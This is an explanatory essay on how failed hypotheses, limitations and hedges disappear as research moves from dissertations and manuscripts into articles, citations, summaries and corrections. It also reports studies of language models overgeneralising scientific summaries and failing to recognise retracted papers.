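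Researchers can count the failed hypotheses that journal articles leave out by comparing the articles with the doctoral dissertations they came from. Dissertations are long enough to include hypotheses that failed, libraries keep them, and their authors often turn them into articles. Retraction Watch's *The chrysalis effect* (2014) describes a study in which O'Boyle and colleagues followed 142 dissertations in management and applied psychology to publication. The name compares the initial results to an ugly caterpillar and the article to a butterfly. Kepes, Keener and colleagues did the same for 63 dissertations by faculty at ten leading American universities in *Questionable Research Practices Among Researchers in the Most Research-Productive Management Programs* (2022). Both teams counted a hypothesis as supported if the result was statistically significant, and Kepes and colleagues also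 required it to be in the predicted direction.

| Study | Text | Hypotheses | Supported | Supported per unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Boyle and colleagues | Dissertations | 1,978 | 889 (44.9%) | 0.82 |
| O'Boyle and colleagues | Articles | 978 | 645 (65.9%) | 1.94 |
| Kepes and colleagues | Dissertations | 2,070 | 760 (36.7%) | 0.58 |
| Kepes and colleagues | Articles | 970 | 577 (59.5%) | 1.47 |

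The ratio more than doubled in both studies. O'Boyle and colleagues attribute the rise to authors dropping non-significant hypotheses, adding significant ones, reversing predictions and altering data.

In the sample from Kepes and colleagues, leaving out failures explains essentially the whole rise in the share of supported hypotheses between dissertation and article. Authors dropped 83 percent of all dissertation hypotheses. Lack of space must explain part of that, since only 28.3 percent of the supported hypotheses reached an article, but just 10.4 percent of the unsupported ones did. These unequal rates were enough to raise the supported share from 36.7 to 61.3 percent. Changed results added almost nothing, because of the 351 hypotheses that appeared in both places, 22 went from unsupported to supported and 21 went the other way. Authors also added 619 hypotheses that weren't in the dissertations,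 but a slightly lower share of these, 58.3 percent, were supported.

Altered results seem to have mattered more in the earlier study, where an unsupported hypothesis was 4.5 times as likely to become supported as a supported one was to become unsupported. In the later study, the ratio was 1.7. Selection also occurs outside management research. *Gray (Literature) Matters* compared social psychology dissertations from 1999 to 2017 with the resulting publications and found that fully supported hypotheses were three times as likely to be published as unsupported ones.

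The management samples include only dissertations that led to an article, so this selection adds to the loss of whole unpublished studies. The counts don't show who made the cuts, and Kepes and colleagues note that editors and referees occasionally ask authors to drop or change unsupported hypotheses. The counts also cover only hypotheses, so they miss abandoned methods such as the weighing, which a student might leave out of the dissertation too.

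### Hypothesising after the results are known

Some of the added hypotheses may have come from looking at the data. In *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesising after the results are known", the psychologist Norbert Kerr named the practice of presenting a hypothesis based on or informed by one's results as if it had come first.

Suppose the packaging-film group predicts that warmth makes the film break down faster. Temperature makes no difference, but the film breaks down faster in wet soil. The group then writes an introduction explaining why moisture should matter and reports that the experiment confirmed this explanation. Readers don't learn that the prediction about temperature failed, or that nobody had predicted the effect of moisture.

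The second omission makes the evidence look stronger than it is, as happens when only one of 20 laboratories publishes. If the group checked many factors, one could easily reach significance by chance, and readers who think the group tested only moisture can't allow for that.

Kepes and colleagues call the 619 added hypotheses only "potentially HARKed", because some may have had another origin. They made up 69.7 percent of the hypotheses in the eight most prestigious management journals and 53.2 percent of those elsewhere. Pressure to tell a good story could explain the difference. Bishop (2019) says in *The psychology of experimental psychologists* that many editors want a good story, even if authors have to fit the hypothesis to the data. She adds that people judge omissions less harshly than false statements, which helps explain why honest researchers fit hypotheses to data.

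Researchers disagree about how much harm HARKing does. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, argues that readers can judge a hypothesis by the reasoning in the introduction, regardless of when the author thought of it. In his example, researchers find that eating apples improves mood, and only then learn that earlier theory links vitamin C to mood and that apples are rich in vitamin C. That earlier evidence supports the hypothesis independently of the new result. He treats hiding the number of tests as a separate fault. *HARKing: From Misdiagnosis to Misprescription* argues that the effect on reliability depends on whether hypotheses chosen after seeing the data had higher or lower prior odds of being true than those chosen in advance. It still calls withholding information undesirable.

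Kerr also noted that readers don't learn what didn't work, a cost that matters more here. Rubin replies that referees or later readers will probably think of any relevant hypothesis the authors suppressed, and can test it if the data are public. He concedes that suppression can hide null results and leave others to repeat uninformative methods. The process he describes is better at correcting conclusions than at preserving a record of what was tried. A referee might suggest temperature as an explanation without knowing that the group had tested it. A public data file would contain the temperature readings, but not necessarily a statement that the prediction had failed.

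### Proofs without the failed attempts

Mathematicians conventionally leave failed approaches out of published proofs. A proof leads from accepted facts to the theorem, and its author doesn't have to describe earlier attempts.

Infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. A natural first attempt at a proof is to assume that a finite list contains all of these primes, multiply them together, multiply by 4 and add 1. No prime on the list divides the result, so one might hope that it has a new prime factor that also leaves a remainder of 1. The attempt fails because the prime factors can all leave a remainder of 3. For example, if the list contains only 5, the result is 21, or 3 × 7.

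Doubling the product, squaring it and adding 1 fixes the problem. For the list containing only 5, this gives 101, which is a prime of the right kind. The method works in general because every odd prime factor of x² + 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The written proof can begin "Let N = (2p₁p₂…pₙ)² + 1". A reader can check every line without learning why the product is squared, and a language model trained on the proof isn't given the reason either.

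In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston examined what mathematical writing leaves out. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and, according to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), used his work as an example. Thurston was concerned mainly with lost ways of thinking, rather than failed attempts. For instance, mathematicians can think of a derivative as a slope, a rate of change or the best straight-line approximation to a curve, but the differences between these start to disappear once they write formal definitions.

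Thurston observed that specialists can often explain a new proof to each other in minutes, with gestures and drawings. The same proof takes an hour as a talk, and as a paper it fills 15 or 20 pages that take hours or days to read. He added that a group of mathematicians can preserve the informal ideas for years through conversation, but newcomers take the written version more literally, so formalism gradually displaces the other ways of thinking, although younger mathematicians rediscover some of the insights. Knowledge of which approaches fail probably also spreads through conversation, and would be just as easy to lose when a group breaks up.

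Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that Thurston, a mathematician of extraordinary power, should be careful about generalising from his own experience to other people's needs. Informal understanding may be enough for an expert who can rebuild the details, but other readers need the full proof. This is a reason to keep the rigorous text, not a reason to avoid recording the failed attempts elsewhere.

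### The case for leaving the search out

A paper exists to justify a claim, and most readers don't need to know how its authors reached it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery" from the "context of justification" partly because scientists and mathematicians publish reconstructions of their reasoning. Kozlov and Stuart defend a mild version of this practice. They argue that researchers often learn what an experiment is about only after seeing the results, so a partly fictional motive in the introduction can help readers, as long as the core content is true.

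Writers also leave out false starts to keep papers short. Dodson (2026), in *Scientific writing is not a murder mystery*, complains of student drafts that reveal the main result near the end and make the reader share "the heartache of every failed assay". She prefers to group material by theme and put control experiments beside the results they support, regardless of when they were done. To illustrate, she rewrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles* as a scientific paper at about a tenth of the novel's length.

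This defence is persuasive for the weighing method and the failed attempt at the theorem, because neither affects whether the final claim is true. A proof is just as valid however many attempts came before it. But the defence doesn't justify leaving out failed tests of the claim itself, because those are part of the evidence.

Bishop calculates how much unpublished studies can change the odds that an effect is real, and the same calculation applies to experiments cut from a paper. Suppose an effect is as likely to be real as not, and each experiment has an 80 percent chance of a significant result if it is real and a 5 percent chance if it is not. A significant result then multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 0.80/0.05, or 16. A null result multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. Three significant and three null results give odds of about 38 to 1 in favour. If the paper omits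 four more null results, including them changes the odds to about 13 to 1 against.

Even where papers are right to be brief, researchers still need somewhere to record the search. Dodson hears about it in the laboratory, in her office and over coffee, but those conversations leave no text. *From ideas to studies* points to memoirs and to inaugural and valedictory lectures, which depend on memory and come mostly from people with successful careers. Tregoning suggests conferences, blogs and social media. Dissertations preserve many failed hypotheses, and notebooks can also preserve failed methods, but few laboratories make their notebooks public. Unless the packaging-film group posts its notebook or writes about the weighing elsewhere, the next group to try it will discover the slime problem for itself.

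## How statements of doubt change in review, publication and citation

By the time the packaging-film group submits its paper, the draft no longer mentions the failed weighing, but it may still express doubt about the result. The group might write in the discussion that all the soil came from one farm and that it doesn't know whether the bacterium works in other soils. In studies that compare papers before and after review, referees and editors mostly prompt researchers to add such sentences rather than cut them.

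### Before and after peer review

Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019), in *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*, compared 446 published reports of randomised trials with the manuscripts first submitted. All the reports appeared in 2015 in BMJ Open or one of 27 BioMed Central journals. Software counted the sentences in each discussion section that acknowledged a limitation. The average rose from 2.48 in the manuscripts to 3.87 in the published reports. Of the 202 manuscripts with no such sentences, 63 had at least one by publication, while only eight of the other 244 lost all of theirs.

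Hedging barely changed. The software weighted each hedge from 1 to 5, and the average score per 100 words rose from 7.07 to 7.30. Keserlioglu and colleagues examined the two papers whose scores changed most and found requests both to tone statements down and to make them less speculative. These opposing requests could cancel out across hundreds of papers, but two papers are weak evidence for that explanation.

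An earlier study by Goodman and colleagues (1994) compared manuscripts at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* before and after review and editing. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* (ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues, 2013) reports that admitting limitations was the weakest of the study's 34 aspects of quality at submission. It was one of those that improved most, but it remained among the weaker ones afterwards.

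Authors seem willing to add statements of limitations when referees or editors ask for them. Stephen (2022), in *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing*, classified 1,430 comments by referees and editors on 40 papers, mostly in public health and research on peer review. Authors changed the manuscript in response to 97 percent of the 37 requests to discuss limitations, but only 37 percent of the 43 requests for additional or different analyses. Admitting a weakness takes much less work than doing a new analysis, so more work may have resolved some of the doubt that review adds to papers.

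None of these comparisons includes a group of papers revised without referees, so some authors might have added the limitations anyway. The two more recent studies also cover only accepted papers. If a referee's objection to a frankly admitted weakness leads to rejection, these studies miss the manuscript, and its author may be less frank next time.

Much of the doubt is missing before any referee sees the paper. Keserlioglu and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which Richard Horton asked researchers about ten papers they had published in *The Lancet*. The researchers often admitted important weaknesses that they had left out of the article. In the trial reports, 45 percent of submitted manuscripts listed no limitations, and 33 percent of the published papers still listed none. Review therefore restores some of the missing doubt, but far from all of it.

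Ter Riet and colleagues examined 300 biomedical papers from 2007 and found that 73 percent acknowledged a limitation in the discussion section, but only 5 percent did so in the abstract. A collection of abstracts without the full papers will therefore contain the findings with almost none of the limitations. Of the papers that acknowledged limitations, 84 percent did not soften their conclusions to match.

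### Fewer hedges per page

Counts over longer periods seem to contradict the evidence from peer review. Yao, Wei and Wang (2023), in *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, found that hedges became significantly less common in research articles in the journal *Science* between 1997 and 2021. Across more than 2,600 articles, uses of about 50 hedging terms fell from 115.8 to 67.42 per 10,000 words, according to a *Science* news report quoted in Behind the Black's *Scientists increasingly put politics over uncertainty in their research papers*. In medical abstracts, almost one word in 100 was a hedge in the 1950s, and the rate has since nearly halved, according to Pesquisa FAPESP.

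Yao and colleagues suggest that authors hedge less in order to promote their work. They point out that hedging fell as positive language in academic writing rose. This is weak evidence, because any two things that change steadily over the same 25 years will be correlated, whatever the cause.

*"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing* (Yang and Guo, 2025) samples 20 articles from each of four fields in 1960, 1990 and 2020. Yang and Guo checked every match by hand, because "could" is a hedge in "this could be a coincidence" but not in "the model could not predict clustering". They also counted boosters, words such as "clearly" that strengthen a writer's commitment to a claim. The last two columns of the table show their hedge counts divided by their booster counts.

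| Field | Hedges per 10,000 words, 1960 | 2020 | Boosters per 10,000 words, 1960 | 2020 | Hedges per booster, 1960 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 143.8 | 88.1 | 68.7 | 43.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| History | 132.6 | 84.3 | 89.7 | 58.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Mechanical engineering | 126.7 | 78.1 | 99.4 | 92.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Physics | 117.9 | 70.6 | 89.9 | 84.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

In education and history, hedges and boosters declined together, which suggests that writers now comment less on how sure they are. In engineering and physics, hedges declined but the drop in boosters was not statistically significant, so the balance shifted towards certainty.

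Another study found the opposite trend in two hard sciences. According to Yang and Guo's review of earlier work, the linguists Hyland and Jiang studied articles from 1965 to 2015 and found that hedges generally increased in biology and electrical engineering but decreased in applied linguistics and sociology. The two studies cover different fields, and 20 articles per field and year is a small sample, so it is unclear whether hedging has declined across the hard sciences.

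Articles also grew longer, so a lower rate of hedging doesn't always mean fewer hedges per article. The education articles Yang and Guo studied averaged about 2,700 words in 1960 and 8,100 in 2020. Multiplying their hedging rates by average article length gives the number of hedges per article, which rose from about 38 to 71 in education, fell from 88 to 78 in history, and stayed near 50 in engineering. Across all four fields, the average article had about 53 hedges in 1960 and 56 in 2020. If much of the added text describes methods and data, which need few hedges, the rate could fall without any claim losing its hedge. This explanation fits physics least well, because physics articles grew only slightly and their hedges per article fell from about 38 to 26.

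Even a real decline in hedges would not show that scientists admit less ignorance. Yang and Guo's list includes "about" and "approximately", and an author who replaces "about 40 degrees" with "39.6 degrees" has become more precise without becoming less honest. Such words make up only about 7 percent of their hedges, but the rest are also a poor measure, because admissions of ignorance often contain no hedge. In the trial reports, sentences admitting limitations increased by more than half while hedging barely changed. To find out whether scientists admit less ignorance than they did in 1960, someone would have to count the admissions themselves.

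### From suggestion to accepted fact

After a paper is published, the people who cite it decide how to report its doubts. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), an anthropological study of a laboratory, Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar sorted scientific statements into five types by how heavily scientists qualify them. The examples here come from the packaging-film project.

| Type | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
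| 1 | Speculation, in private or at the end of a paper | Bacteria like this one might someday clear landfills. |
| 2 | Tentative claim that needs more research | Our results suggest that the bacterium may digest the film. |
| 3 | Claim attributed to a source | The group reported that the bacterium digests the film. |
| 4 | Unqualified fact, as in a textbook | The bacterium digests the film. |
| 5 | Knowledge so familiar that specialists don't state it | A laboratory orders the bacterium to digest film and doesn't explain why. |

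Latour and Woolgar argued that researchers try to persuade colleagues to drop the qualifications from their claims and treat the claims as established facts. A citation counts as a qualification in their scheme, because it reminds readers that particular people made the claim and could be wrong.

They also concluded that scientists construct facts rather than discover them, a view that *Latour's Prosaic Science* (1991) criticises as anti-realist. The five types are useful even if one rejects that conclusion, because they describe only how people word a claim, and a false claim can also reach type 4.

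Some authors keep the hedge when they cite a hedged claim. Of 50 later articles that paraphrased five hedged conclusions from ecology papers of 1980 and 1981, 32 kept a hedge. A 1996 article dropped the hedge from a paper by Stephenson, whose 1980 experiment "suggests" that branches abort more fruit after larvae eat their leaves. The article stated that herbivores "can increase the rate of fruit abortion". The share of hedged citations showed no clear trend over 20 years, but 50 articles are too few to detect a modest one.

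Small, Boyack and Klavans (2019), in *Citations and certainty*, measured how often sentences citing more than a million biomedical papers contained "may", "could" or "might". For papers that did not mainly describe a method, the rate fell from 9.5 percent in the year of publication to 6.9 percent 20 years later, with the fastest decline in the first five years. The rate was also lower for heavily cited papers, by roughly two percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of citing sentences.

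This fits Latour and Woolgar's account, but the rate can also fall without any citing author dropping a hedge. If researchers stop citing doubtful claims that fail, the claims they still cite after 20 years will be the ones that held up. The trend can also reverse. The share of hedged citations of a 2005 paper on cancer and small RNA molecules rose from 5 percent after four years to 15 percent after ten, as new questions arose about its clinical use. Even in the first year, more than 90 percent of citing sentences contained none of the three words. Some of those sentences will have used other hedges or cited results that needed none, so the figure is only an upper limit on how many lacked doubt from the start.

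### A hypothesis that became a fact through citation

Checking whether a claim deserved to lose its hedges requires tracing it through the papers that repeat it. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that β-amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the medical database PubMed for every English-language paper that addressed the claim and found 242, with 675 citations supporting what they wrote about it.

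Ten papers reported experimental data on the disputed claim. Four, all from one laboratory, supported it, and six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories and examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and no more than five in any of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the citations to these data, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each.

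Nobody had refuted the critical data. Other researchers didn't cite them, and many may not have known they existed, since no review article mentioned them. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so citing authors were avoiding the unwelcome results rather than the laboratory. The laboratory itself never again cited one of its two critical papers.

Supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, to 636, while critical citations reached only 21. Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains of references that lead from one paper to another, and found 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. Path counts multiply with each added link, so 636 against 21 is the fairer comparison. But 95 percent of the paths ran through four review articles by a single research group, which shows how few papers spread the claim.

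Doubt disappeared most visibly from a related claim about timing. One paper had proposed that the deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later article cited that paper for the unhedged claim that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg calls this change "citation transmutation". In all, 27 papers made the claim about timing, as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact. Nine of the 37 citations they gave for it were to papers that contained no statement about timing. Similar distortions appeared in eight of nine funded grant proposals that Greenberg obtained from the US National Institutes of Health.

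Greenberg suggests that null findings spread poorly partly because there is little more to write about them. A laboratory that finds a protein can publish a series of papers on what the protein does, citing the first paper in each, while a laboratory that doesn't find it has no reason to return to the subject.

Greenberg's study covers a single claim, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a citation is supportive. A second investigator checked only 17 percent of the papers, although these included all the ones with primary data. Greenberg also did not test the claim experimentally. In *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* (2015), Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues later challenged the order of events, putting inflammation before degeneration. Greenberg's case is strong evidence that citation alone can turn a hypothesis into an accepted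 fact, but it can't show how often this happens.

### Evidence or repetition

Dropping a hedge is justified if new evidence supports the claim. Suppose the packaging-film claim starts with even odds of being true. Under the assumptions in Bishop's calculation, each independent success multiplies those odds by 16. The claim then has a 94 percent chance of being true after one success and a 99.6 percent chance after two, at which point "may" is too weak.

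A review article that only repeats the first result doesn't change the odds that the bacterium digests the film, and neither do ten more reviews that cite that review. A textbook can end up stating that the bacterium digests the film after either new evidence or mere repetition. A reader of that sentence, or a model trained on it, can't tell from the wording which of the two removed the doubt. Finding out requires the papers in between, including any that found no digestion.

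Readers can check the cited source to judge whether dropping a hedge was justified. It may have been if the source contains new data on the same question. But if the source is only another review, or does not discuss the point, the author has added certainty without evidence. Greenberg used software to find the most influential papers, but had to read them to learn which ones contained relevant data.

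Some evidence never appears as a published replication. Small and colleagues found that scientists hedged less often when citing methods papers than when citing other papers. Hedges appeared in 5.9 percent of the sentences citing methods papers in the year of publication and in 2.8 percent after 20 years. One plausible reason is that every laboratory that uses a method also tests it. If a technique for measuring carbon dioxide failed regularly, its users would notice even if none of them published a study of it.

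Keeping a statement of doubt can also be a mistake. Once several laboratories have confirmed a result, an old "may" is out of date, and a training corpus with many such sentences could make a model too cautious about settled findings. Dropping hedges and limitations matters for documented ignorance only while the question is still open.

### Summaries by people and machines

Many people read about research only in summaries, and writers may leave out more of the doubt when they summarise. The University of Michigan School of Information reports that some science journalists convey similar certainty whichever journal published the study. Language models now write summaries too, and those posted online can enter later training corpora.

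Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

- dropping a quantity or a reference to the people studied, so that a result about some patients becomes one about patients in general;
- changing the past tense to the present;
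- turning a finding into a recommendation.

In one example, the original text reported that either of two once-weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without certain other treatments. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

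For 100 medical abstracts, Peters and Chin-Yee counted how many texts contained at least one of these broad conclusions. They gave the models a plain request for a summary, and gave some models a second version that also told them not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
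| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model tested this way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, that null result is ambiguous, because the model produced twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts contained, with a p-value of 0.064 in the main analysis.

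Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with human experts, using 100 full medical articles that specialists had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists', which did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure. The specialists were writing for other experts, so press officers might not have done as well.

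The measure is strict, because a summary counts as broader even if it only changes "was associated with" to "is associated with", which many readers would hardly notice. Some broad conclusions may also be justified by evidence outside the paper. But the dulaglutide summary shows that the errors can be serious. Counting hedges would miss many of them, because the broader claims often still contained words such as "may" or "suggests", even when they left out who took part and for how long.

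Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that post-training is partly responsible, because human raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a model could overgeneralise even if its training corpus preserved every limitation.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of these models in March 2025, and developers have since replaced them. The results are a poor basis for predicting how their successors would do, because the count for OpenAI's models with a plain request rose from 34 to 50 to 65 and then fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5. Researchers could repeat the test on current models with the same abstracts and coding rules, but until then the 2025 percentages should not be applied to those models.

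## Retractions, withdrawals and errata, and their separation from the claims they correct

Most corrections appear on a separate page from the article they correct, as the packaging-film group's did. A corpus can therefore contain a claim without its correction.

### How researchers take back a claim

A retraction is a journal's announcement that readers should no longer rely on a paper. An erratum, or correction, fixes part of a paper and leaves the rest in place. A withdrawal here means taking back a preprint, a paper posted online without peer review. In a silent replacement, someone changes the text without announcing it.

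| Record | Who makes the change | What remains of the original | What explains the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction | The journal, sometimes at the authors' request | Usually the full paper, often with a label | A notice, usually on its own page |
| Withdrawal | Usually the author | Earlier versions of the preprint | A comment, often one sentence long |
| Erratum | The authors and the journal | The full paper, sometimes with the error fixed | A notice that describes the error |
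| Silent replacement | The author or the website's owner | Nothing, unless someone saved a copy | Nothing |

Some cases don't fit neatly into the table. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) includes one from the psychologist Julia Strand. She had reported in 2018 that people needed less effort to understand speech in noise when they watched a circle that pulsed with the sound. While trying to extend the work, she found that her program had added a delay to the timer whenever the circle was absent, and that this delay had produced the effect. The journal invited a replacement article but never retracted the original, which now links to the replacement. A crawler that saves the original's text but not the link still stores the false finding.

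An institution can also fix a document and explain the fix somewhere else. In November 2026 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, delayed *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*, a report on corrections and retractions, because some references gave authors' first names wrongly. During the delay, the National Academies wrote on the report's page that publication was "temporarily paused". They published the explanation and an apology on a separate page, *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), so a crawler stores them only if it collects that page.

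### How many papers, and how long people keep citing them

The Retraction Watch Database, a public list of retracted papers, passed 68,000 retractions in November 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads*. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record, according to the Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH, 2026). Journals now retract about two papers per 1,000 each year. In Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026), the doctoral researcher Anton Sokolov says that rate measures "cleanup", not how much bad research is still in circulation.

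Far more unreliable work probably remains in circulation than has been retracted. *Retraction data are still useless*, a blog post from January 2026, puts the unreliable share of the unretracted literature at 40 to over 80 percent. That range depends heavily on what counts as unreliable, but even a tenth of its low end would be at least 20 times the current retraction rate.

Retractions are also slow, typically coming about 2.4 years after publication, according to *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a Chinese news article about the National Academies report. A crawler that saves a paper before then can't save the retraction notice, because it doesn't exist yet. The report recommends that editors finish most reviews of a questioned paper within 12 weeks. Nobody knows how long these reviews take now, since journals seldom disclose when they first heard of a problem.

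Thornhill (2026), in *Retracted, but still cited*, matched the retractions in the database to an open index of citations. Of the citations to retracted papers that had a usable date, 323,756, or 33.4 percent, came after the retraction. The share ranges from 18.7 to 45.0 percent, depending on where one draws the line between before and after. Half of the citations made after retraction came more than 614 days later, and a quarter came more than four years later. Some citing authors will have finished writing before the notice appeared, but that is unlikely to explain such long gaps.

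A late citation isn't always an endorsement. Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism has been cited 1,519 times since its retraction in 2010, and many of the citing authors were presumably discussing it as a famous case of bad science. But most retracted papers are obscure, and few authors have a reason to discuss their retractions. Among those with any late citations, the median number is three. The 33.4 percent is therefore an upper limit on how often people still cite retracted work as sound, but the true figure is probably not much lower.

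Retracted claims also reach widely read reference works. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) identified 833 retracted papers cited on 900 Wikipedia pages.

### WithdrarXiv

Journal retractions are a poor source of honest mistakes, because many concern plagiarism or corrupted peer review. Withdrawn preprints are a better source. The retraction researcher Vedran Katavić points out in Pesquisa FAPESP that peer review generally removes factual and methodological errors, so these preprints contain many mistakes that would never have reached a journal.

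Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected over 14,000 withdrawn papers in WithdrarXiv, a dataset covering the preprint repository arXiv from its start in 1991 to September 2024. For each paper, they extracted the comment in which the author or an administrator explained the withdrawal. They grouped similar comments by computer, read the groups and settled on ten categories, then had GPT-4 assign every comment to one. On 1,620 comments they also labelled by hand, GPT-4 scored 0.96 out of 1.

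| Reason for withdrawal | What one comment reported |
|---|---|
| Critical error | An integral converges, although the paper claimed otherwise |
| Incomplete work | The approach works for discrete chiral symmetry but doesn't extend easily to the continuous kind |
| Part of another publication | Most of the correct portion is now in a different paper |
| Not novel | The result follows from a well-known theorem |
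| Typos | A symbol in the paper should have been a different one |
| Administrative or legal | The authors were waiting for permission to reproduce two pictures |
| Plagiarism | The text overlapped with a Wikipedia article on redshift |
| Breach of arXiv policy | The submission contained a personal attack |
| Personal | A collaborator didn't want the paper posted yet |
| Not specified | The authors had decided to withdraw it |

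Critical errors were the most common reason, with 6,018 cases, or about 40 percent. Another 3,143 cases involved incomplete work, 2,843 involved inclusion in another publication, and only 136 involved plagiarism. The comment about chiral symmetry, a property of some physical theories, is close to a full report of a dead end, because it gives both what the authors tried and the range in which it works.

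Few withdrawal comments on arXiv identify the error precisely. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) collected 1,225 cases in which the author named a specific error that a reader could find in the manuscript. Many other comments were as vague as "withdrawn due to some mistakes". Some looked specific but probably weren't. Several authors used the same sentence, blaming "a crucial sign error in equation 1", apparently because arXiv had once offered it as a template.

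Authors who withdraw a paper because someone else had the result first often don't identify the earlier work. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examined 26 such papers in mathematics and found that only 12 of the authors did.

The public dataset is also incomplete because Rao and colleagues left out withdrawals made for personal reasons and let authors ask for their papers to be removed. One author had written, "I am ashamed to have written this paper." Leaving out such a comment removes little useful information, since it doesn't describe the error, and it spares the author some embarrassment.

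### One withdrawn paper, version by version

The paper with the integral shows what a crawler can and can't recover. On page 7 of the first version, the author claimed that the integral in equation 14 does not converge to a finite value as x approaches 1/2. The author later realised that it does converge, called the mistake fatal and withdrew the paper.

Withdrawing a paper from arXiv adds a new version without deleting the old one. The abstract page then shows the author's comment and links to the earlier versions. What ends up in a corpus depends on when the crawler visits and which of these pages it saves.

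| Visit | Page saved | Text in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | First version | The argument and the false claim, with no warning |
| After the withdrawal | Abstract page | The comment that the integral converges, without the argument that depended on it |
| After the withdrawal | First version | The argument and the false claim, still with no warning |
| After the withdrawal | Both, joined into one document | The argument, the false claim and the reason it fails |

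A reader or a model can connect the mistake to the reasoning that led to it only when the comment is joined to the paper. By itself, the comment is a sentence about an unexplained equation, and a quality filter may discard it for being too short.

Another paper in WithdrarXiv was withdrawn twice, at its third and fifth versions, so the authors evidently tried again in between. A crawler that saved only the fourth version would have the second attempt with no sign that either had failed.

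### The Loss-of-Confidence Project

Authors sometimes stop believing their own papers even though nobody has retracted them. After the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had reported, Rohrer and colleagues invited other psychologists to make similar statements about their own work. To qualify, an author had to have lost confidence in the main result because of a problem in the theory, design or analysis, and had to accept responsibility for that problem. A failed replication by other people was not enough.

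The project received 13 statements, about papers with 1,559 citations between them. Seven authors described some form of p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting those that give favourable results. Christopher Chabris, for example, studied 16 chess masters and concluded in 1992 that the right half of the brain matters more for recognising positions. He and his co-author had tried several rules for discarding unusual trials and chosen an uncommon one that gave the result they expected, which readers could not have learned from the original paper. He writes that the claim may still be true, "but not because of our experiment".

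Two of the 13 cases changed the status of the original article. Strand's paper was replaced, and Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine had a paper on make-up and testosterone retracted after a colleague who wanted to use their public data noticed a flaw in the analysis. Chabris's doubts, by contrast, appeared in a different journal 29 years after the original paper.

Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 researchers, 44 percent of whom had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Researchers had publicly disclosed only 17 percent of these losses of confidence, mostly in later papers, conference talks or social media posts that had no direct link to the original paper. Among those who had kept quiet, 68 percent didn't feel sure enough to speak up, 46 percent thought the finding had attracted too little attention to matter, and 33 percent worried about hurting their co-authors.

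The survey spread through social media and mailing lists, so the 44 percent is not an estimate for all scientists. The 17 percent could well be too high, because people who answer such a survey are probably more comfortable than most with admitting mistakes.

### Do language models recognise retracted papers?

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The test was meant to be easy, since the papers had attracted a lot of attention on social media and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

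| Model | Retracted papers recognised, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

All three models missed the same 125 papers. When they did recognise a retraction, their explanations were usually wrong or very general.

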